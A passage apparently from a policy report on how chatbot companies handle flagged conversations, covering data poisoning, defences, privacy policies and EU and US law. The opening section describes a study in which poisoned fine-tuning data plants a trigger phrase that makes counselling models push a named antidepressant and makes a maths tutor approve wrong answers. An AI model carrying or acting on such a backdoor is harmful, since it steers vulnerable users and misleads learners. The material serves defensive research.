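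Xia and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of Chinese counselling conversations. With 500 poisoned conversations included, the phrase led the models to recommend a named antidepressant straight away in 82% to 92% of cases. Without the phrase, they did so less than 0.5% of the time, and the quality of their counselling stayed about the same. With 100 poisoned conversations, the phrase worked in only 8% to 19% of cases.

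They also tried to repair one of the poisoned models. The table shows how often three versions of the attack still worked.

| Defence | Names a drug at once | Leads up to a drug over three replies | Keeps steering towards treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| Preference training on safety data | 85.1% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama Guard checks each answer | 56.7% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
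| Reinforcement learning for safety | 50.8% | 49.3% | 77.0% |

The figures in the last column exaggerate the attack's effect, because they count suggesting professional help as steering, and that is often the right thing to say to someone in despair. An unpoisoned model given the same conversations was counted as steering 59.7% of the time, so the poisoning added about 27 percentage points, and most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. The other two columns are more worrying, since an unpoisoned model never named a drug.

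The study is a poor guide to ordinary chat logs for two reasons. The attackers wrote both sides of the conversation, while a chatbot's user writes only one. And 500 poisoned conversations is a large number compared with 4,759 genuine ones in one dataset and 2,382 in the other. But the problem extends beyond counselling. When the researchers added 60 poisoned conversations to 2,262 maths lessons, the model approved a student's wrong solution in 98.7% of tests that included the trigger.

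Xia and colleagues checked only the content of the conversations. They did not test whether the company could have caught the pair by looking at who they were, how often they worked together or where their records came from.

### Limits, delays and tests

Since polite poison can look just like good data, the more promising defences use information that isn't in the text.

The simplest defense is to limit how much each account can contribute. If a company trains on no more than five conversations per account, 250 poisoned conversations require at least 50 accounts, and 100 malicious ratings require 20. This stops a single bored user, though not a determined group, and nobody has to decide whether a conversation is malicious. Phone or payment checks make each extra account more expensive.

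Trust scores give more weight to accounts with a good record. They are of little use for new accounts, which lack a history, and an attacker can build up a good record before trying to corrupt the data. They also conflict with separating chats from user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, because a company can't judge an account's record once that link is broken. The company could calculate the score first and pass on only the score, or replace the ID with a code that nobody on the training team can trace.

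Waiting before training on conversations also helps, but only if the company uses the time to check them. After some weeks, it can leave out conversations from accounts it has since banned and look for sudden bursts of similar ratings. BlenderBot 3's training in batches made this kind of check possible, whereas Tay's tweets went out at once.

Provenance means keeping a record of where each example came from. The record can't identify poisoned examples, but it limits the damage once someone has found one. If a counselling conversation turns out to be poisoned, the company can find everything else its two contributors supplied and retrain the model without it. If the company hadn't kept records, it would have to search the whole dataset for poisoned text that looks harmless.

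The last chance to catch poison is to test the trained model, but ordinary tests are bad at finding backdoors. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has a chance of only

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

of containing it even once. Testers do better if they have a suspicion. They can look for phrases that are unusually common in one contributor's data, or train a small model with and without a doubtful source and compare the two. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before seeing how the company will inspect the data and the model.

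None of the studies tested all of these measures together on a real chatbot's users, so the case for account limits, delay and provenance rests mostly on reasoning about what an attacker would have to do. The evidence for user-level trust comes from small experiments with simulated trolls.

### Excluding by hostility, by account or by source

Excluding hostile conversations stops the crudest attempts, such as users flooding a chatbot with slurs in the hope that it will learn them. It does almost nothing to stop deliberate poisoning, and it may even help the attacker slightly by removing angry complaints about a poisoned chatbot's advice.

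Excluding accounts catches repeat offenders even when they are polite. But if the company judges accounts by how often a toxicity filter flags them, it compounds the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 2% of most users' messages but 10% of messages in a certain dialect, and the company excludes anyone with at least two flags in 20 messages. If the mistakes are independent, it excludes about 6% of most harmless users but 61% of those who write in the dialect. Limiting each account's contribution is fairer because the limit applies to everyone equally. The company can then reserve exclusion for accounts with better evidence against them, such as a burst of coordinated false ratings.

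Excluding data by its source offers the most protection. If a company fine-tunes its chatbot only on answers from its own staff, vetted contractors or its own models, an anonymous user can't add an example directly. But the company loses some of what it could have learned from real users, and it has to trust the people it vets. Xia and colleagues' two attackers met all the requirements for contributors, and Souly and colleagues also mention contractors as a possible route for an attack.

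Using suspect conversations to train a safety classifier instead of the chatbot doesn't remove the risk, because the trolls in Ju and colleagues' study corrupted a safety classifier. They did it with false labels, so a company can still train a classifier on attackers' messages if it uses labels from reviewers it trusts and ignores the attackers' own ratings.

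## What AI companies say they do with flagged conversations

Outsiders can't see a company's training data, so the best public evidence of what happens to a flagged conversation is the company's own terms, privacy policy and help pages. These documents limit what the company may do with the conversation but seldom show what it does within those limits. Two documents from one company can also describe the same rule differently.

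### Anthropic's exception for flagged chats

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's ordinary chats only if the consumer had opted in. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic then gave users of Claude's free and paid personal plans until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic described it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic asked every user to choose, but its contract allows training unless the user refuses.

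The exception for flagged chats is older than this change. In its February 2024 terms, Anthropic promised not to train on private chats unless the user had given feedback on them or the company had flagged them for safety review. It has since described the exception in several ways. The table's last row relies on ConductAtlas, a website that shows old and new versions of companies' policies side by side.

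| Document | What Anthropic does with flagged chats | Purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, February 2024 | "May use or analyze" them, including to train models for its trust and safety team | Detecting and enforcing breaches of the usage policy |
| Help page, undated | "May use or analyze" them, including to train models for its Safeguards team | Detecting and enforcing breaches of the usage policy |
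| Consumer Terms, October 2025 | "Will use" them for "model training", even after an opt-out | Detecting harmful content, enforcing policies or advancing safety research |
| Privacy policy, July 2026 | "Will use" them for "model improvement", even after an opt-out | The same |

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are broader than the help page. They don't mention any particular team's models, and they add safety research to the list of purposes.

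If a user who has opted out tries a jailbreak and Anthropic's system flags the chat, every version would allow the company to train a Safeguards classifier on it. The Consumer Terms would probably also allow Anthropic to train Claude itself to refuse the jailbreak, as a way of enforcing its policies. Anthropic's help page doesn't rule this out, since it mentions the Safeguards models only as an example, but a reader of the page wouldn't expect it. Neither document seems to allow using the chat to make Claude better at coding.

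Many users will never notice the exception for flagged and rated chats. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), a summary of the July changes, says users can control whether their conversations are used to improve the company's models, but it doesn't mention flagged or rated chats.

A flag also affects how long Anthropic keeps a chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its storage systems within 30 days. If the user allows training, it may keep a de-identified copy in its training systems for up to five years. It keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven years. It may keep chats longer if it needs them to combat violations.

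An automated flag is enough to trigger the two-year retention period, so a filter's false alarms affect privacy as well as training. At the error rates in the earlier worked example, most chats kept for this reason would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

Users can stop some of these uses. If they delete a chat or turn off the training setting, Anthropic won't use the chat in future training, but it can't remove the chat from a finished model and won't remove it from a training run already in progress. Anthropic doesn't use Incognito chats to improve Claude, but its retention page has no rule on whether it may train a safety classifier on a flagged one.

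### OpenAI's silence on training

OpenAI may train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. It does not train on Temporary Chats. Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down overrides the opt-out, so users who complain about a bad answer this way give up some privacy.

The rules for flagged chats are less clear. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (18 May 2026) allows the company to monitor anything users submit in order to prevent fraud, crime and misuse. If OpenAI bans an account or a piece of content for breaking its rules, it may keep the data after the user deletes it, with no stated time limit. But the policy's sections on use, retention and user controls contain no exception like Anthropic's, and they neither allow nor rule out training on flagged chats when the user has opted out.

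OpenAI hasn't reserved an exception to the opt-out, which could mean that opting out covers all training. But the policy's example of training is the models that power ChatGPT, so OpenAI might regard training a safety classifier as part of preventing misuse, which the policy allows whatever the user's settings. This reading is plausible because the company trained its moderation tool on production traffic in 2022. A newer version of the policy took effect on 10 September 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, still allows training unless the user opts out.

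### Google's human reviewers

When a user's Keep Activity setting is on, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to train its models on their chats. Google deletes the chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals.

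The reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' answers. Of the three companies, Google says most clearly that a chat with a harmful answer can help train the chatbot. Its process resembles the correction method that worked better than deletion in Epifano's experiments.

When a user turns Keep Activity off, Google generally doesn't train its AI models on their future chats. It still stores the chats for 72 hours and may use them, including through human review, to protect itself, its users and the public. It may also anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services.

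Google's explanation of its legal grounds in the EU and UK gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protecting people from harm. It doesn't limit this to users who have Keep Activity on. A safety classifier is an AI model, so it is hard to tell whether Google may train one on chats from users who have turned the setting off.

Google's exception for feedback is broader than the other companies'. If a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours, including any files and connected-app data in them. Feedback about one conversation could therefore give Google unrelated ones too. Google may use these chats to develop its AI, and it keeps feedback for up to three years if its staff have reviewed it.

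### The Stanford comparison

The widest comparison of these rules is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford. They examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that users see only when logged in. They coded every document by hand, using categories based mostly on California's privacy law, and a second person reviewed the coding of each.

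The researchers took Anthropic's change that autumn into account when they found that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. They had less evidence for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's written policies didn't address the question, so they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists the company as "Not Specified". They also found important rules scattered across secondary pages, and had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

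They found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft limit how long they keep ordinary chats, but also appear to keep some data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. A published limit of 30 days or 18 months may therefore not apply to conversations that a company considers abusive.

The companies also differed in how they treated children's chats. Anthropic didn't allow users under 18 but didn't verify ages. Microsoft accepted teenagers but left their chats out of training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no separate rule for teenagers' chats, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on them by default. The inference is reasonable, but the companies had not confirmed it.

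The study focused on ordinary chats, didn't compare exceptions for flagged ones, and didn't include xAI. The Meta and Microsoft rows below come from it and may be out of date. "Silent" means the company's document doesn't address the point, and "not checked" means the table makes no claim either way.

| Company | Consumer chats by default | After opting out | Flagged chats | Rated chats | Retention | Business customers |
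|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training allowed (July 2026) | No training on old or new chats, with exceptions (undated) | Used despite an opt-out (July 2026) | Used despite an opt-out (July 2026) | Deleted chats 30 days; training data 5 years; flagged text 2 years; safety scores 7 years; rated chats 5 years (undated) | No training without permission (September 2026) |
| OpenAI | Training allowed (March 2026) | No training on new chats (March 2026) | Silent on training (May 2026) | Whole chat may be used despite an opt-out (undated) | Deleted chats 30 days; longer after a ban, with no limit given (May 2026) | No training unless the customer opts in (March 2026) |
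| Google (all August 2026) | Training allowed while Keep Activity is on | No training on future chats, with exceptions | Silent on training the chatbot; safety uses continue | Last 24 hours of chats may be used despite an opt-out | 18 months; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; 3 years if reviewed | Different terms may apply |
| Meta (all May 2025) | Training allowed | No clear way to opt out | Not checked | Not checked | No fixed limit | Not checked |
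| Microsoft (all May 2025) | Training allowed | Opt-out available | Not checked | Not checked | Time limit for ordinary chats | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Whether a user who accepts such terms has validly consented to them is a legal question that the documents can't settle.

### Keeping business data without training on it

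Unlike consumers, companies that pay for a chatbot are usually opted out of training by default. OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, and Anthropic promises in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission. But rating an answer can count as permission. When someone does this in one of its commercial products, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI shows the feedback button on its developer platform only if the organisation has turned on sharing.

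Some customers also have zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its strongest models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company keeps all prompts and answers from Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar ability for at least 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt, hoping one will work, and a system that deletes each request after checking it can't link them.

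Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when the automated system flags something, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. Consumers saw no change because the company was already storing their chats.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. The rule did not let Anthropic train on the data, but customers objected to the storage itself. Anthropic said many of them, especially in regulated industries, would have had to notify their own customers and update contracts because another company now held their data. Review by Anthropic's staff was also a problem for some customers, who work under strict rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug safety reports. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report,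 quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which the company was then testing with a few customers and planned to start rolling out in September. It works roughly as follows:

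1. The customer stores its conversations on its own systems, or on OpenAI's systems with an encryption key that only the customer holds.
2. Automated software looks for patterns across related conversations. One user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software and later, in a separate chat, about which security tools can detect remote access.
3. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. The customer gets the full alert.
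4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can appeal and may choose to share the conversations as evidence.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. It also keeps conversations in storage that the customer controls and checks them automatically, but it sends warnings to the customer's own security team. This suits a bank whose employee has lost a password, but it would be less useful if the customer were the attacker, since the warnings would then go to the attacker.

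After the September announcement, customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. The announcement changed who held the data, though some headlines described it as the end of the retention requirement.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The system was in public beta, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The system's warnings contain no prompts or answers, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies may use the conversations to train models or classifiers.

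At the start of December, 30-day storage was still the default for six Claude models, including Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention while they moved to the new system.

Consumers thus have much weaker protection than large business customers. Anthropic may still train on a flagged chat from a consumer who has opted out, but if a bank uses the new safeguards, Anthropic can't train even a classifier on its flagged conversations. The terms differ because large customers were able to negotiate, while consumers got standard terms. The business data would also be useful, since training a classifier requires examples of attacks on businesses, including those with stolen passwords. Under the stronger protection, Anthropic has to learn about such attacks in other ways, for instance from reports,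 its own testers or generated examples.

### Whether flagged chats reach the chatbot

The exceptions for flagged chats matter mainly to people who have opted out. Everyone else has allowed the company to train on their chats, and in the documents described above, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't promise to leave out the flagged ones. Any of the three companies could therefore train its chatbot on an abusive conversation from a consumer with the default settings.

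Whether an abusive conversation is used for training depends on filters that the companies don't describe in their policies. Meta's engineers reported that a safety filter removed such conversations before annotators saw them, at least for the company's AI characters. Another company might send them to reviewers first, because they contain the answers that most need correction. Google's policy suggests that the company sends some harmful exchanges to reviewers, but doesn't specify how many or what happens to the user's side of the conversation.

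When a user has opted out of training at Anthropic, it is unclear which models the company may still train on their flagged conversations, because "model training" could refer only to safety classifiers or also to Claude. If it includes Claude, the user's jailbreak may become an example in refusal training. The Consumer Terms allow both, and Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by naming the models it trains on these conversations.

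The policies also don't cover how a company corrects its mistakes. Anthropic reverses some bans on appeal, but its retention page has no rule on whether a successful appeal also cancels the flag, shortens the two-year storage period or removes the chat from a training set.

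## Consent and privacy law

Anthropic's terms allow it to train on flagged chats even when the user has opted out. A company that does this needs a justification other than consent. Some people who attack a service may lose the right to refuse, but European law also gives rights to users whose chats were flagged although they attacked nobody, and to people who are mentioned in flagged chats but have never used the chatbot.

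### Whether attackers can refuse

Philosophers call the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing forfeiture. Applied to chatbots, the argument has five steps:

1. People normally have a right to decide whether a company trains on their conversations.
2. Someone who knowingly tries to harm others loses the right to object to measures needed to prevent that harm.
3. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a fraudulent email is knowingly trying to harm others.
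4. Training a safety classifier on the jailbreak helps to prevent such harm.
5. The user therefore can't object if the company uses the jailbreak for this purpose.

A jailbreak might entitle a company to use the attack for defence, but not to use it for unrelated training, such as improving the chatbot's poetry, or to use the user's other conversations. Similarly, a shopkeeper may show security footage of a burglar to a locksmith even if the burglar objects, but may not sell the footage to a film studio or publish letters from a bag the burglar dropped.

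The third step fails for many users. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to make it swear has broken the rules but threatened no one, and someone who calls it useless may not have broken any rules. Whether the fourth step holds depends on the kind of misuse. Invented attacks were enough to train Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but real prompts have clearly improved classifiers for other kinds.

Even where all five steps hold, they apply only to real attackers. A novelist whose villain sets off the filter has done nothing wrong and lost no rights. When harmful chats are rare, most flagged chats can come from people like her. Her chat might help train a classifier, but that doesn't cancel her right to refuse. The company could ask for permission when she appeals the flag.

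A person in crisis who keeps asking which dose would be lethal isn't attacking anyone. Training on such conversations might help a chatbot respond better to the next person. But people may stop asking for help if they think strangers will read what they write, so a company would do better to ask for permission later or have clinicians write the examples.

Children are less responsible than adults for what they do. A 12-year-old who copies a jailbreak from a video may know that it is against the rules but have little idea what the company will do with the chat. The company often can't tell that the user is a child. If a conversation makes clear that the user is a child, the safest course is to leave that conversation out of training.

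The argument is weakest for third parties. If a man names his former partner in an abusive chat, nothing he does can forfeit her rights, and his agreement to the company's terms doesn't mean she has consented.

### Product improvement and security monitoring

Security monitoring is better justified by its benefit to all users than by anyone's guilt. Airports search all passengers because everyone on the plane benefits, and the search would be pointless if people carrying weapons could decline it. The same reasoning can justify checking chatbot messages for attacks. A company can still improve its chatbot if some users refuse to contribute their conversations, so a setting that lets them choose is a reasonable way to ask for consent to training for product improvement. Security monitoring needs clear notice and strict limits instead.

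The airport comparison best supports checking a message as it arrives. It gives weaker support for storing the message for two years, and weaker still for training on it, because an airport doesn't need to keep photographs of every suitcase it searches. Training a safety classifier is still closer to monitoring than to product improvement. Refusal training falls between the two because it protects people but also changes the product. A company that wants to do refusal training on chats from people who have opted out should at least tell them.

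Many users don't know what they have agreed to. *What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,994 privacy concerns from 1,531 Reddit discussions about five chatbot providers with the providers' policies, and identified 3,137 gaps. Of these, 40.7% were due to users' lack of awareness and 36.6% to policies that did not address a feature specific to AI. People who discuss privacy on Reddit are probably better informed than most, so acceptance of the terms is poor evidence that a typical user has agreed to an exception for flagged chats.

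### A flagged chat under European law

Suppose Lukas, who lives in Vienna and has opted out of training, writes to a chatbot: "My ex, Anna Huber, is bipolar and steals from her employer. Write messages that will frighten her into coming back." The chatbot refuses. He tries twice more, and an automated filter flags the conversation.

The chat contains personal data about both Lukas and Anna, including her name, details about her health and an accusation of theft. It also suggests that Lukas is planning to threaten her, which may be a crime. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the company, but probably not to Lukas for typing this, because it exempts what people do in their private lives.

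**Legal basis.** Under Article 6, a company needs at least one of six grounds to use personal data, including consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation and the company's legitimate interests. Lukas has refused consent to training, and Anna has neither consented nor signed a contract, so legitimate interests is the realistic ground for training on the chat.

**Compatible purpose.** Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the company told Lukas when it collected his chats that it trains safety classifiers on flagged ones, that is one of the original purposes. If it didn't, Article 6(4) lists factors to consider, including how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the people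 concerned. Training a classifier to detect threats is closely related to enforcing the rules Lukas broke, but making the chatbot wittier is not. *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* points out that every new use, even a compatible one, still needs a legal basis under Article 6(1).

**Sensitive data.** Anna's bipolar disorder is health data. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Lukas can't give explicit consent for Anna, and she hasn't made her illness public.

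The EU's prohibition on processing sensitive data, such as health information, may be the hardest obstacle for a company that trains on chats. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Read strictly, this could make it unlawful even to answer a user who mentions someone's illness, though it is hard to believe anyone intended that. A company can remove the mention of the illness before training, but it is unclear whether this would satisfy the court, because the company had already collected it.

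**Criminal offences.** Article 10 of the GDPR allows the use of data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. It is less clear whether one person's accusation against another counts as such data. The UK has kept a version of the GDPR, and according to *What is criminal offence data?* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the term can cover suspicions and allegations, as well as data used specifically to learn about someone's criminal behaviour.

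On that view, Article 10 is a bigger problem for security use than for product improvement. A label such as "threatens a former partner" attached to Lukas's account records a suspected offence, even if the chat never mentions the police. A company can reduce the problem by separating the label from his identity before training, though it may need to keep the two linked to make decisions about his account.

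**Objection.** When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 lets people object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Preventing threats might be compelling enough to override Lukas's objection, but a general wish for a better chatbot probably wouldn't be. Anna can object too, but she is unlikely to know the chat exists. Article 14 normally requires a company to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, but the company would probably rely on the exception for disproportionate effort. Telling Anna might help her, but it could also alarm her or provoke Lukas.

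**Erasure.** Article 17 of the GDPR gives anyone whose personal data appears in a chat the right to have it deleted in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it, has used it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after the person objects. The company may keep data that it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. Removing a chat from a trained model is harder than deleting it from storage.

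### The balancing test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the national regulators, explained in 2024 how legitimate interests apply to AI. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a company has to pass three tests:

1. It has a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, precisely described and real at present.
2. It needs the personal data for that interest, and there is no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing.
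3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

The opinion gives developing a chatbot and improving threat detection as examples of possible legitimate interests, so product improvement and security could both pass the first test. The other two tests depend on the facts of each case. The table applies the tests to Lukas's chat.

| Question | Training a safety classifier | General improvement of the chatbot |
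|---|---|---|
| Is the interest legitimate? | Yes, if the company describes the threat precisely | Probably, if the company says what it wants to improve |
| Does the company need this chat? | Perhaps the way Lukas words his request, but not Anna's name or illness | Hardly, since it has plenty of ordinary chats |
| Would Lukas expect this use? | Perhaps, if the company warned him clearly | No, because he opted out |
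| Would Anna expect it? | No | No |
| What could go wrong? | False accusations, a ban or a leak | The chatbot could repeat details about Anna |

Security use does better in this comparison, but the second test is still hard to pass. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a company can achieve its purpose with a model that doesn't involve any. It suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones. For Lukas's chat, a company could go further and have a model write a new request in which an invented person uses the same tactic to frighten an invented former partner, so that the example no longer involves Anna. Producing the new example would still need a legal basis because it involves reading the original, but the company would then struggle to explain why it also had to train on the original.

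The third test depends largely on what people can reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, a sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish this. Other factors matter too, for instance whether the data affect only the service that the same user receives or change the model for every customer. The EDPB also quotes a 2023 judgment on Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that product improvement could override users' rights, especially children's. That case concerned Meta's large-scale combining of data from different sources, not AI training, so it doesn't rule out product improvement in general.

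If a company fails the third test, it can try to change the result with extra safeguards. The EDPB's suggestions include an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting data and training on them, which gives people time to object. The delay would also help to catch poisoned data. But safeguards count as extra only if the law doesn't already require them, so deleting data the company should never have kept doesn't count.

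The opinion explicitly does not address Articles 9 and 6(4), and it barely discusses Article 10. A company could therefore pass all three tests for Lukas's chat and still break the law because the chat mentions Anna's illness or the accusation of theft.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The part about the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are not yet law.

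In April 2026, member states opposed adding the article on AI training to the GDPR, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a common position on 21 October that includes a version of the article. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council and Parliament cannot negotiate a final text with the Commission until then.

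KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the new article 88 bis, which would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. They would have to apply safeguards and respect the right to object whatever their legal basis. Training data could contain sensitive information only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of answers and away from third parties.

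Critics and supporters disagree about how much this changes. noyb's *AI*, a statement by a European privacy group, argues that the article would let companies assume that their interests override everyone else's. KIberblick argues that the balancing test would still apply, because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. If KIberblick is right, companies would mainly gain certainty about an argument many already use.

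For Lukas's chat, the most important change would be the exception for sensitive data. It might allow a company to keep the chat if the company had missed a trace of Anna's illness in it. But flagged chats get more scrutiny, so a reviewer or a second model would probably notice the illness, and the company would then have to delete it. The accusation of theft isn't sensitive data in this sense, so the exception doesn't appear to affect the Article 10 problem.

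### Iruda and the fine on OpenAI

South Korea provides a clearer example of enforcement than Europe does. In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman. Some users sexually harassed it, and it made hateful remarks about minorities, so the company withdrew it within weeks. It also sometimes gave out what looked like real names and addresses.

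Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion private messages without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The messages came from roughly 600,000 people who had uploaded their conversations to the company's other apps, one of which analysed how much a romantic partner liked them. Many of Iruda's replies came from a set of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties.

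In April 2021, South Korea's data protection regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $93,000. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned developing new services, but the regulator decided that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected this to include a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

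The case resembles Anna's in that only one of the two people in the message exchange had uploaded it. Removing names would have helped, but intimate details can still identify someone.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough about doing so, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

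A court in Rome annulled both on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had decided the case. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* explains that the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Dublin as its European base in February 2024. Under the GDPR, a company with such a base answers mainly to the regulator there. The Garante had started its investigation earlier but did not issue its decision until November 2024, when the Irish regulator was already responsible for the case. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether the training was lawful.

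Other European regulators had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land. None of these decisions settles whether a company may train a safety classifier on a chat like Lukas's.

### Privacy rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' rights depend largely on where they live. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the strongest state law, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. The Act gives people the right to know what a company has collected about them, to correct or delete it, and to stop the company from selling or sharing it. They can also limit the use of sensitive information, and a company may not treat them worse for exercising these rights.

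These rights are narrower than they seem. The right to stop the sale of personal data doesn't prevent a company from training its own model on that data. The right to limit the use of sensitive information applies only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about the person, which usually isn't the aim of ordinary chatbot training. Companies may also refuse to delete data that they reasonably need for security.

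Anna would have less protection in California than in Vienna. California's right to deletion covers only information a company collected from the person making the request, and the company got Anna's details from Lukas. She could ask what the company holds about her, but she would first have to suspect that it held something.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms of service or privacy policy. The FTC took a similar view in 2004, when it brought a case against the maker of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme for applying a new privacy policy to data the company had already collected.

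If a company promised to use flagged chats only to enforce its rules, then reworded its terms and trained its chatbot on old flagged chats, it would be making the kind of change the FTC staff warned about. Asking every user to choose, as Anthropic did in 2025, is much safer, although users can only make a real choice about uses that the company explains.

The FTC can require a company that breaks these rules to delete both the personal information it collected and the AI algorithms trained on it. It has done so in three cases, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. One was against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected information from children through a diet app. As of 2025, the FTC had taken no such action against a large developer of language models.

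Children under 13 have stronger federal protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal information. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. An amended rule bans companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and most companies have had to comply with it since April 2026. The FTC also said that companies need separate parental consent before they give such data to others for AI training.

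A company whose general chatbot bans young children can avoid many of these duties as long as it doesn't know that a user is a young child. Reviewing flagged chats makes the duties harder to avoid. If a reviewer reads "I'm 11 and my teacher is an idiot", the company may have actual knowledge of the user's age, and sending the chat to a training team would be unwise.

In the EU, a child can consent to an online service at 16, but member states can lower the age to 13. This rule applies only when the company relies on consent. If it relies on legitimate interests instead, the user's age counts in the balancing test.

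### Child sexual abuse material

Sexual images of children need separate treatment because possessing them is a crime in the United States, the UK and many other countries. A company can't assume that it may use them even to train a safety classifier, because collecting them to detect abuse doesn't make them legal to hold.

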